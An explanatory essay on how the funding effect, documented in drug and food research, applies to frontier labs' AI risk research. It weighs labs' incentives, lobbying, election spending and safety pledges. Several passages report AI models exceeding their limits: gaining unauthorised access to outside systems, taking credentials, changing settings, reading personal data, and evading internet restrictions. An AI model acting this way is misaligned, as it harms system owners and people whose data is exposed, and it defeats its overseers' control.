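# Judging AI risk research when it is unclear which finding the sponsor prefers

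## The funding effect and its need for a known preferred result

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor. A sponsor is whoever pays for a study, runs it in-house, or controls the access it needs. In *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University, traced the idea to the mid-1980s. Social scientists at that time compared drug studies funded by private companies with similar studies funded by governments or nonprofit organisations, and found that the outcomes correlated with the source of funding. Researchers have since reported the same pattern in work on tobacco, toxic chemicals and food.

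Readers use the funding effect as a shortcut when they guess which way a study leans from who paid for it, but this requires knowing which result the sponsor prefers. The shortcut is tempting for research on AI risk because the companies that build the most capable AI systems also produce or fund much of that research, but people disagree about which results those companies prefer. Most of the evidence for the funding effect comes from medicine, where hardly anyone disagrees about what the sponsor prefers.

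### Drug and device trials

The largest collection of that evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes, Schroll and Bero for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review covers 75 papers, 27 of them added since an earlier edition, that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

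Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often than independent studies (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions more often (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51, 29 papers). Their conclusions matched their results less often than in independent studies (0.83, six papers), which suggests that some of the difference in conclusions arises when researchers write up their findings.

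Reading the methods sections and throwing out the badly run trials doesn't remove the funding effect. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies on the standard checks for risk of bias from randomisation, allocation concealment, loss of patients and selective reporting. The sponsored studies did better on blinding. In an older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, Lexchin and colleagues (2003) found 13 studies that had analysed methods, none of which reported that industry-funded research was of poorer quality. They attributed the gap in results partly to weak comparators and partly to publication bias.

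In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero, the senior author of the 2017 review, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That is more confident than the review's own grades, which were moderate for the efficacy results and low for the conclusions. The findings on harms were weaker still. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no effect or an effect in either direction. This makes the lesson harder to apply to AI risk research, which is mostly research on harms.

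In the workshop proceedings *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023), Bero described a study of review articles on secondhand smoke. She and a colleague looked at each review's topic, year, peer-review status and sponsor, and found that only the sponsor predicted whether the review called secondhand smoke harmless.

The effect also isn't universal. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) examined 568 randomised trials in intensive care and found no evidence that the industry-funded ones gave more favourable results. They reached unfavourable conclusions slightly more often than the others (21.3% against 18.2%), though the difference was not significant. Krimsky allows for such cases in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, where he says the effect holds "on a population scale,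 not on a one-to-one determinative scale". A study's funding source is evidence about which way it probably leans, but can't show that the study is wrong.

### Red meat and heart disease

A recent example from outside medicine's drug trials concerns food. López-Moreno, Fresán, Marchena-Giráldez and colleagues (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, gathered 44 clinical trials on unprocessed red meat and risk factors for cardiovascular disease. They counted a trial as industry-related if any author declared an affiliation or financial tie to the red meat industry, and they graded each trial's outcome as favourable to meat, neutral or unfavourable. Their percentages work out to these counts:

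| Reported effect of red meat | Industry-related trials | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 23 | 4 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 11 |

No industry-related trial reported an unfavourable result for meat, and no independent trial reported a favourable one. The likely reason is the choice of comparison. Of the 23 trials that compared red meat with other animal proteins, 16 found a neutral effect, while 7 of the 10 that compared it with plant proteins found an unfavourable one. Both kinds of trial can be honest and well run, but a sponsor that prefers to compare beef with chicken rather than beans will get a more favourable result without anyone altering the data.

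However, *Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no bias by funding source in its subgroup analyses, and it rated 71% of the beef-industry trials as having low risk of bias, against 40% of the others. López-Moreno and colleagues themselves rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low. The table shows a large split in what trials report, but it is less settled how much of that split reflects a distorted estimate of meat's effect.

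### Rival makers of antipsychotics

All the comparisons so far share a weakness. A firm that has studied its drug for years may pay only for trials it expects to win, in which case a high rate of favourable results would reflect good judgement. Comparing trials of the same two drugs, some sponsored by one drug's maker and some by the other's, would help rule this out.

As new antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia came onto the market, their makers funded head-to-head trials against each other's products. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of which had some company funding. They replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts from the sponsored trials with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had paid for the trials each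 rated which drug came out ahead.

The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts. If sponsorship made no difference and the drugs were equally good, it would have won in about 15. The two physicians never disagreed about which drug had won. When Heres and colleagues counted only the peer-reviewed abstracts, the sponsor's drug won in 19 of 21.

The results also contradicted each other, as the title suggests. According to Bioethics Today, olanzapine beat risperidone in all five trials funded by Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, while risperidone won three of the four funded by Janssen, which makes risperidone. Good judgement about which drugs to back can't explain that, because the two drugs can't each be better than the other.

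Two drugs can't each be better than the other under the same conditions. Heres and colleagues read the full reports to see how the conditions differed, and dose was one of the clearest examples. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best range for risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more movement-related side effects and no extra benefit above that. Risperidone's maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors consistently used higher doses, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg, though the earliest trials probably predate the evidence on dosing. In several comparisons, investigators capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. The trials also differed in which patients could enter, how close two drugs had to be to count as equivalent, and how much space the report gave to unwelcome side effects.

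Heres and colleagues stressed that nobody had proved that any one of these choices changed a result, and that the only way to test this was to rerun the trial without the suspected flaw. Most of the choices were subtle, and they saw no sign that sponsors had set out to mislead. They also thought industry trials were often better run than independent ones.

The mechanism hardly matters to someone reading such a trial, though. Lilly wants olanzapine to beat risperidone and Janssen wants the opposite, and everyone knows this before the trial starts. A reader can predict the winner from the sponsor's name alone, and in this sample would have been right nine times out of ten.

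### What the inference needs

Some kinds of funding should worry a reader more than others, as the philosopher K. C. Elliott argues in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*. The antipsychotic trials are a good guide to which kinds. Three conditions must hold before a reader can infer that a result leans a company's way because the company paid for the research.

The funding effect requires a sponsor that can influence the work, not just pay for it. A firewall is a rule or arrangement that keeps the sponsor from influencing a study's design, analysis or publication. One trial in the antipsychotic set had something similar. A drug company gave it supplementary funding but had no input into collecting or reporting the data. Heres and colleagues left that trial out of their blind rating.

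The preferred finding is the result that would benefit the sponsor most, for one specific claim and one audience. *The Funding Effect* (2013), a draft essay, defines the effect as a correlation between research findings and the financial interests of the funders. Researchers must decide what those interests are before they can look for the correlation. This is usually so easy that it goes unnoticed, but it does take some judgement. A finding of "no difference" is a failure for a company testing its new drug against a placebo, but good news for the meat industry when the public suspects red meat of causing heart disease. López-Moreno and colleagues relied on that judgement when they pooled favourable and neutral outcomes and found that the industry-related trials were nearly four times as likely to report one or the other.

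In the National Academies' proceedings, Bero described how sponsors can influence the choice of question, the method, the conduct of the study, and publication. Influence on the choice of question is the hardest to see from outside. An analysis of research funded by Coca-Cola found that the company was much more likely to fund work on exercise than work on sugar. A reader could find nothing wrong with any of the exercise studies and still get a lopsided picture of what makes people fat. As an example of influence on publication, Bero described company documents showing that a drug maker would publish results only if they showed a statistically significant benefit.

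Critics of this reasoning often point out that money isn't the only thing that biases research. A nutrition scientist who favours plant-based diets may find what she expects to find. Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, accepts this but sees a difference. Researchers' beliefs can bias results in any direction, so repeating a study with investigators who hold other beliefs should expose the error. Financial ties, she writes, always push towards the sponsor's commercial interest. "Always" is too strong, given the intensive care trials. The contrast is still useful, but it holds only where people can agree on what the commercial interest is.

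### How drug approval fixes the answer

In drug research, the approval process makes the sponsor's preferred result clear in advance. In the United States, a company can't market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for a stated use. Approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, and a judgement that its benefits outweigh its risks. The sponsor and the regulator discuss ahead of time what a trial will measure. If the drug beats its comparator on that measure, the company can apply to sell it; otherwise, the company may have wasted years and a great deal of money.

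There is a single decision, and the sponsor wants a particular outcome from it. A critic of the pharmaceutical industry and a Lilly executive would agree on which result Lilly was hoping for. Much the same is true when approved drugs compete, as in the antipsychotic trials, because everyone can tell which result a company prefers from the product it owns.

Regulation also helps because the FDA receives study protocols and full reports, which researchers can compare with what the company later publishes. Bero lists such comparisons among the main ways people have learned how sponsors influence results.

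### Where AI risk research differs

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, and outside researchers often depend on them for access. A high-risk finding is a result showing that an AI system is more dangerous than people thought, and a low-risk finding is one showing that it is less dangerous.

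A lab that tests its own models can influence the result, because it chooses which dangers to look for, how hard to look, and what to write up. It is harder to tell which finding the lab prefers. It might gain from a low-risk finding, which helps it sell its products and avoid restrictions, or from a high-risk one, which advertises how powerful its models are and may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Serious people hold each view. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale, so there is no equivalent of the FDA's decision on a drug to show which result would benefit the sponsor.

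Suppose a lab reports that its new model can break into computer systems with little human help. A reader who thinks labs want to look safe will treat this as an admission against interest and mostly believe it. Another reader, who knows the same facts about the funding but thinks labs profit from alarm, will treat it as advertising and discount it. If the lab then reports that the model is no use for building biological weapons, the first reader will doubt the result and the second will mostly believe it. Whichever reader is wrong about the lab's motive is correcting in the wrong direction, and may end up further from the truth than someone who ignored the sponsor.

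Researchers measured the direction of bias in drug studies without having to argue about motives, by comparing sponsored studies with independent ones. But Bero notes that this method gives no answer when the companies that make a drug have sponsored all the studies of it. AI risk research comes close to that situation wherever a study needs access that only the lab can grant, because the lab is then a sponsor even if it pays nothing. Lilly and Janssen contradicted each other as rival sponsors, but readers can't count on AI labs to do the same. If every frontier lab gains from the same kind of finding, their studies could all lean the same way.

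## List what the sponsor gains and loses from each finding

A reader who can't tell which finding a sponsor prefers can still list what the sponsor would gain and lose from each one. Critics of frontier labs' warnings describe what the labs gain from high-risk findings. The losses have had less attention, although in October 2026 one lab had to describe them to investors at great length.

### The case that high risk pays

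In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what businesses gain from fear of AI. Companies that train large models, he writes, have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Fear also brings cheap publicity, lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, and creates work for firms that help others comply with new rules.

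Ng doesn't think people need to plan any of this. He has seen them make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive praise or attention, grow more alarmist, and then keep going because they want to stay consistent. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, also thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who put up enormous sums expect to be paying for something extraordinarily powerful.

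Many critics focus on the regulatory moat, meaning rules that only large incumbents can afford to meet. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

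Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argued that safety warnings can protect the big labs from competitors without any new law. In September 2026 he told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that the labs' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies list their shares. He said the big labs present themselves as the safest bet, so they are favoured by investors and by the chipmakers and technology companies that can gain from supplying them with computing power. Smaller competitors then can't grow. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, and "using the safety as the reason".

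Rolfes was predicting where the industry is heading, and he named no smaller company that has lost its funding this way. His argument also depends on alarming news making a lab look careful. In the months before he spoke, the leading labs' AI agents had hacked into outside websites, and that news could just as easily make the labs look careless.

Some critics think a lab also gains when attention to one kind of danger draws attention away from another. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the same reporters that talk of existential risk pushes aside present risks, such as military AI systems that people already use to kill. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, points to job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. If they are right, a lab may welcome a finding of high risk in the distant future but dislike a finding of high risk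 now.

### The case that low risk pays

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe what could hurt the investment. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of them in effect list what the company would lose from high-risk findings.

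Anthropic tells investors that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency", could significantly damage its business. Regulators have already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could hold it to stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. The regulation Anthropic calls for would also apply to Anthropic, and could slow its growth. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces several of the relevant passages in full.

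Other costs come from customers, courts and insurers:

- If a dangerous ability emerges only after release, the company may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.
- People could sue over harm that its models cause, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes.
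- No single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and it owes many of those payments however much capacity it uses, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A finding that delayed a new model by six months would cut the company's income without cutting those costs by much.

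An S-1 is one-sided evidence, however. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because investors who lose money may sue over an omitted one. The form has no section for explaining how a company profits from its own warnings. In an article carried by Mint, Associated Press reporters wrote that enormous risk, combined with enormous potential, was in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

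Outside experts have also worried more about labs wanting too little regulation than too much. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom they recruited from companies that develop general-purpose AI. Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, whereas the classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture holds that incumbents seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. The study is small and more than two years old, and it records what experts feared, which may differ from what the companies wanted.

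### Splitting risk into separate claims

These two cases conflict less than they seem to. Ng, Sacks and Rolfes are mostly talking about how powerful the models are and how dangerous rivals are, and they expect these claims to impress investors and legislators. The costs in Anthropic's filing mostly come from models that misbehave, safeguards that fail and users who come to harm. "AI risk" covers all of these, so whether a lab gains from it depends on which risk is meant.

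The table covers five claims and five audiences for a closed-model lab, which keeps its models' parameters private and sells access to them. Each entry gives the finding that benefits the lab and a confidence rating. "Sure" means that nearly all the known incentives point one way, "fairly sure" that most do, and "guess" that the evidence is thin. "Unclear" means that there are substantial incentives on both sides. Nobody has measured these preferences, so the entries are judgements. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

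| Claim | Investors | Customers | Legislators | Courts | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous capabilities | High-risk (fairly sure) | High-risk (guess) | Unclear | Low-risk (fairly sure) | High-risk (guess) |
| The model is misaligned | Low-risk (fairly sure) | Low-risk (sure) | Low-risk (guess) | Low-risk (sure) | Unclear |
| Our safeguards work | Low-risk (sure) | Low-risk (sure) | Low-risk (fairly sure) | Low-risk (sure) | Low-risk (fairly sure) |
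| Rivals' or open-weight models are dangerous | High-risk (fairly sure) | High-risk (fairly sure) | High-risk (guess) | Little at stake | High-risk (guess) |
| Present harms are serious | Low-risk (fairly sure) | Low-risk (fairly sure) | Low-risk (fairly sure) | Low-risk (sure) | Low-risk (guess) |

The row on safeguards is the easiest to interpret, because hardly anyone the lab deals with would think better of it after learning that its safeguards fail. A lab reporting that its filters block requests for help with weapons is in much the same position as a drug maker reporting that its drug works. A reader can discount both reports in the same way, without deciding whether the lab's executives are sincerely worried about extinction.

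There are small exceptions. A lab that wants binding rules for the whole industry has some reason to argue that voluntary safeguards fall short. Some customers also dislike the safeguards. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But that dispute was over which uses the company prohibited, and most buyers would still want to hear that its controls work.

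Most entries in the misalignment row are losses for the sponsor, because a model that acts against its owner's wishes is a bad product. The entry for recruits is mixed. Some researchers join a lab because they think the problem is serious, while others leave for the same reason, as Jacob Coxon did when he publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

AI labs rarely welcome an uncontrolled incident, even at another company. Anthropic tells investors that a significant incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". The entry for legislators and rivals' models is therefore only a guess. A lab may gain from a test showing that a downloadable model could help a criminal, but lose if a criminal then uses the model that way.

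Legislators' responses to findings about dangerous capabilities are also the hardest to predict. Regulation protects a large lab from competition only if the rules are too burdensome for small companies but manageable for large ones, and alarming legislators could instead lead to a ban or no new rules at all. After Coxon's resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the labs as in "full panic" about losing control of the politics. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, called a briefing for senators. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax".

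The sponsor's gains and losses also depend on which capability is tested. Skill at breaking into computers overlaps heavily with skill at programming, and CNA reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and do office work. A frightening hacking result is therefore also evidence of a good product. Almost no customer pays for help with biological weapons, so a frightening result there benefits a lab much less, beyond giving a general impression of power. A reader who suspects that a lab's hacking result is advertising and a reader who suspects that its weapons result is false reassurance could therefore both be right.

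A closed-model lab profits most by combining several rows of the table and claiming that the technology is dangerous, that other people's versions are worse and that its own is under control. This is what Ng means when he writes that fear lets a company play the saviour. The critic Gary Marcus made a related charge when he told Agence France-Presse that the labs' talk of a slowdown came off as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public's hostility to AI. On his reading, the labs gain by looking careful. Readers should judge each of these claims separately when a lab's report combines them, because the lab has an interest in reporting both high capability and effective safeguards.

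### When the sponsor can use either finding

A lab can sometimes benefit from either result. If a new model does well on a hacking test, the lab can advertise the model's power, and if it does badly, the lab can release it with fewer restrictions. A sponsor in that position has little reason to bias the test and more reason to influence how people interpret the result and how many hear about it.

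Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its IPO filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. These facts fit at least three explanations: the models may be very capable, the company may have set up its tests badly, or the models may be misaligned. Investors could take the first as good news, the second would be embarrassing but fixable, and the third would worry almost everyone.

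Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It had gone further in an earlier letter to Congress, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration account may still be correct, and Anthropic's motive for preferring it doesn't count against it. But the motive is a reason to check the logs of what the models did, since Anthropic had the most reason to shape its explanation of them.

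People can disagree about which way the same document leans. Mills calls the risk section of Anthropic's filing "an unusually candid warning". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mills compares the filing with those of other companies going public, none of which has warned investors about anything like human extinction. Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Readers need to agree on what an unbiased version would contain before they argue about which way the filing is biased.

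### Incentive stories that fit any result

It is easy to make up an incentive story for any result. Someone might argue that people who study AI risk exaggerate it because their jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Someone else can reply that AI developers play it down because their profits and status depend on the risk being low. The same arguments can be made about nuclear war or climate change. If a critic can reverse an explanation this easily, it fits any finding and gives no reason to expect one over another.

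This objection holds against the claim that labs bias research on "AI risk" in general. It also holds when someone chooses the motive after seeing the result, calling a frightening report hype and a reassuring one a cover-up. Amodei has similarly defended his company by saying that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every costly decision it has made. Critics have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser. Their examples include LeCun, who then worked for Meta, a developer of open-weight models. Ng is open about his loyalty to open source. He also concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

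The objection fails when the claim and the audience make the sponsor's preference clear in advance. Nobody could plausibly argue that Anthropic profits when its customers learn that its safeguards don't work, or that Eli Lilly would want olanzapine to lose a trial. A reader can test whether the preference is clear. Before reading the result, they can write down which finding the sponsor would prefer and which finding would count against that theory of the sponsor's interests. If no finding would count against the theory, it can't help to interpret the study.

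### Sponsors with other businesses

An open-weight developer has different entries in the table. It can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove the safeguards. Evidence that open-weight models are dangerous therefore threatens the way it releases products, so it clearly prefers the low-risk finding when dealing with legislators. Its investors still want to hear that its models are strong, so the finding that suits it best is that its model is excellent at ordinary work but helps criminals no more than a search engine does.

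A chipmaker earns money when people train and run more AI, whoever makes it. Rolfes thinks that Nvidia can benefit from deals with the giant labs, which would give it a small interest in protecting their advantage over competitors. But a finding that slowed the whole industry would cost Nvidia far more. In a phone call he took onstage, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump he agreed that there had been excessive alarmism about AI.

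On at least one question, these differences let readers compare findings from sponsors with opposing interests, much as rival trials of antipsychotics do. A closed-model lab gains if open-weight models turn out to be dangerous, and the people who release those models lose. If both report that an open-weight model gives real help to someone building a weapon, the funding effect is a poor explanation for their agreement. Their agreement that safeguards work would be much weaker evidence, because both would like it to be true.

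## Test the supposed preference against the sponsor's conduct

A list of gains and losses is still a theory about what a lab wants, and readers can check it against what the lab does. Paying to defeat a bill or holding back a finished model is better evidence of the lab's preferences than calling for caution in an interview, because those acts require the lab to give something up.

Even an act that requires a sacrifice from a lab is useful evidence only if labs that prefer high-risk findings and labs that prefer low-risk ones differ in how likely they are to do it. Let p be the reader's initial probability that the sponsor pushes towards the high-risk finding. To update p, the reader estimates how likely the act would be from a lab that prefers high-risk findings and divides that by how likely it would be from a lab that prefers low-risk ones. Multiplying the old odds by this likelihood ratio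 gives the new odds. If p is 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1 and p to 0.75. A ratio of 1 leaves p unchanged.

Much of what people cite about the labs has a ratio close to 1. Lobbying spending is an example, because a lab would hire lobbyists either to get rules that hurt its rivals or to avoid rules. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a subject in a disclosure doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes a given provision.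 Readers therefore need to know which positions a company lobbied for, as well as how much it spent.

### What the labs asked legislators for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, which places strict requirements on systems it classes as "high-risk". OpenAI had sent them a paper in 2022 arguing that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself.

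If OpenAI had simply wanted rules too expensive for small rivals, it should have welcomed the label, but it argued for the low-risk finding when legislators were about to act. It could still consistently support a licence and oppose the label, because the licence would have applied to models above some threshold of ability, while the label threatened products that OpenAI was already selling.

California's SB 1047, in 2024, was a harder test, because the labs had to take sides on a specific bill about catastrophic risk. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt and follow safety protocols, and The Nation (2024) described an "extraordinary lobbying effort" against it. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, even though many opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic did so only after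 legislators had taken its feedback into account. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that this proved the critics who alleged regulatory capture "exactly wrong".

Lab opposition to California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, counts against the idea that large labs welcome any law that grows out of alarm about AI. It counts less against the idea that they would welcome a law designed to suit them. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, distinguishes licensing from liability. A licensing system might favour established companies, but SB 1047 relied on liability for harm, starting at $500 million in damage or a mass-casualty event. A lab that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors could have opposed the bill because it offered the wrong kind of rule.

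OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken opposite sides on liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes. The shield would cover the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including cases where AI helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon (Fortune, 2026). Tolomia (2026) explained in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

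OpenAI's support has a ratio near 1, because even a company that profits from talk of catastrophe would rather not be liable for one. Anthropic's opposition is more informative, because Anthropic would face the same liability. It is less informative if the bill was unlikely to pass, since opposing it would then have brought good publicity at little risk. The bill could also affect research. If a court can treat a company as reckless for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, the company has a reason to keep that knowledge out of its published reports.

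### Money in the 2026 elections

The labs' leaders also put money behind candidates. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. A network of them called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, began a few months later. The two mainly disagree about whether Congress should override state laws with a single national standard or let states keep their own safeguards, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

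Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their largest clash was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary, in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

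Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposed Bores, who wrote one of the country's strictest state AI laws. The gift is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI's leaders want strict rules to keep out competitors. The money was his own, and after the Bores race OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that he backed out of a second gift of the same size. OpenAI's preference may therefore depend on which people there are deciding.

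Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. Either sincere worry about AI or a wish for rules that burden rivals would explain these gifts. Readers don't have to choose between these explanations to set p, because in both cases Anthropic wants legislators to act, and high-risk findings help persuade them.

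The side that wanted more regulation spent more in the midterms, contrary to a common complaint. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that all the money is on the side of no regulation, which may be roughly true of lobbying.

### Commitments, pauses and a shelved model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also promises to set public safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and to report regularly on the risks of its models.

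In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI said they first reacted badly, mainly because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more positively because the reports and goals would make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report.

A pledge to pause is good advertising for a company that presents itself as careful, and it doesn't constrain the company until it has to pause. Anthropic gave up its pledge, which suggests that it thought it might have to pause and valued the freedom to keep building more than the advertising. But removing the pledge also changed Anthropic's incentives. Under the old policy, evidence that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards could have stopped work at the company, which gave it a reason to avoid finding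 any. The same evidence would now do Anthropic less harm, so it has less reason to play the danger down. Some critics think the pledge never bound Anthropic, since the company could always rewrite its own policy. If they are right, we can infer little from its removal.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. In late September it paused again, more broadly, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman had also signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its own stock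 market listing while safety risks were mounting.

The two-week pause could have been publicity. It was short and came when OpenAI needed to look responsible, so OpenAI would have done it whether it was worried or only protecting its image. The shelved release is harder to explain as publicity, because OpenAI gave up sales of a flagship model days after Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of a year, citing the danger of misuse. It had no commercial product then, so it got attention without giving up sales.

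A more ordinary explanation for the shelving is that a model that ignores its limits is a faulty product, and companies routinely hold back faulty products. This explanation fits the misalignment row of the earlier table, where the lab would prefer to report that its model behaves. OpenAI's own testers still produced the unwelcome result, and the company acted on it. That is a reason to think OpenAI interfered little with this test, but not that it had hoped for a bad result.

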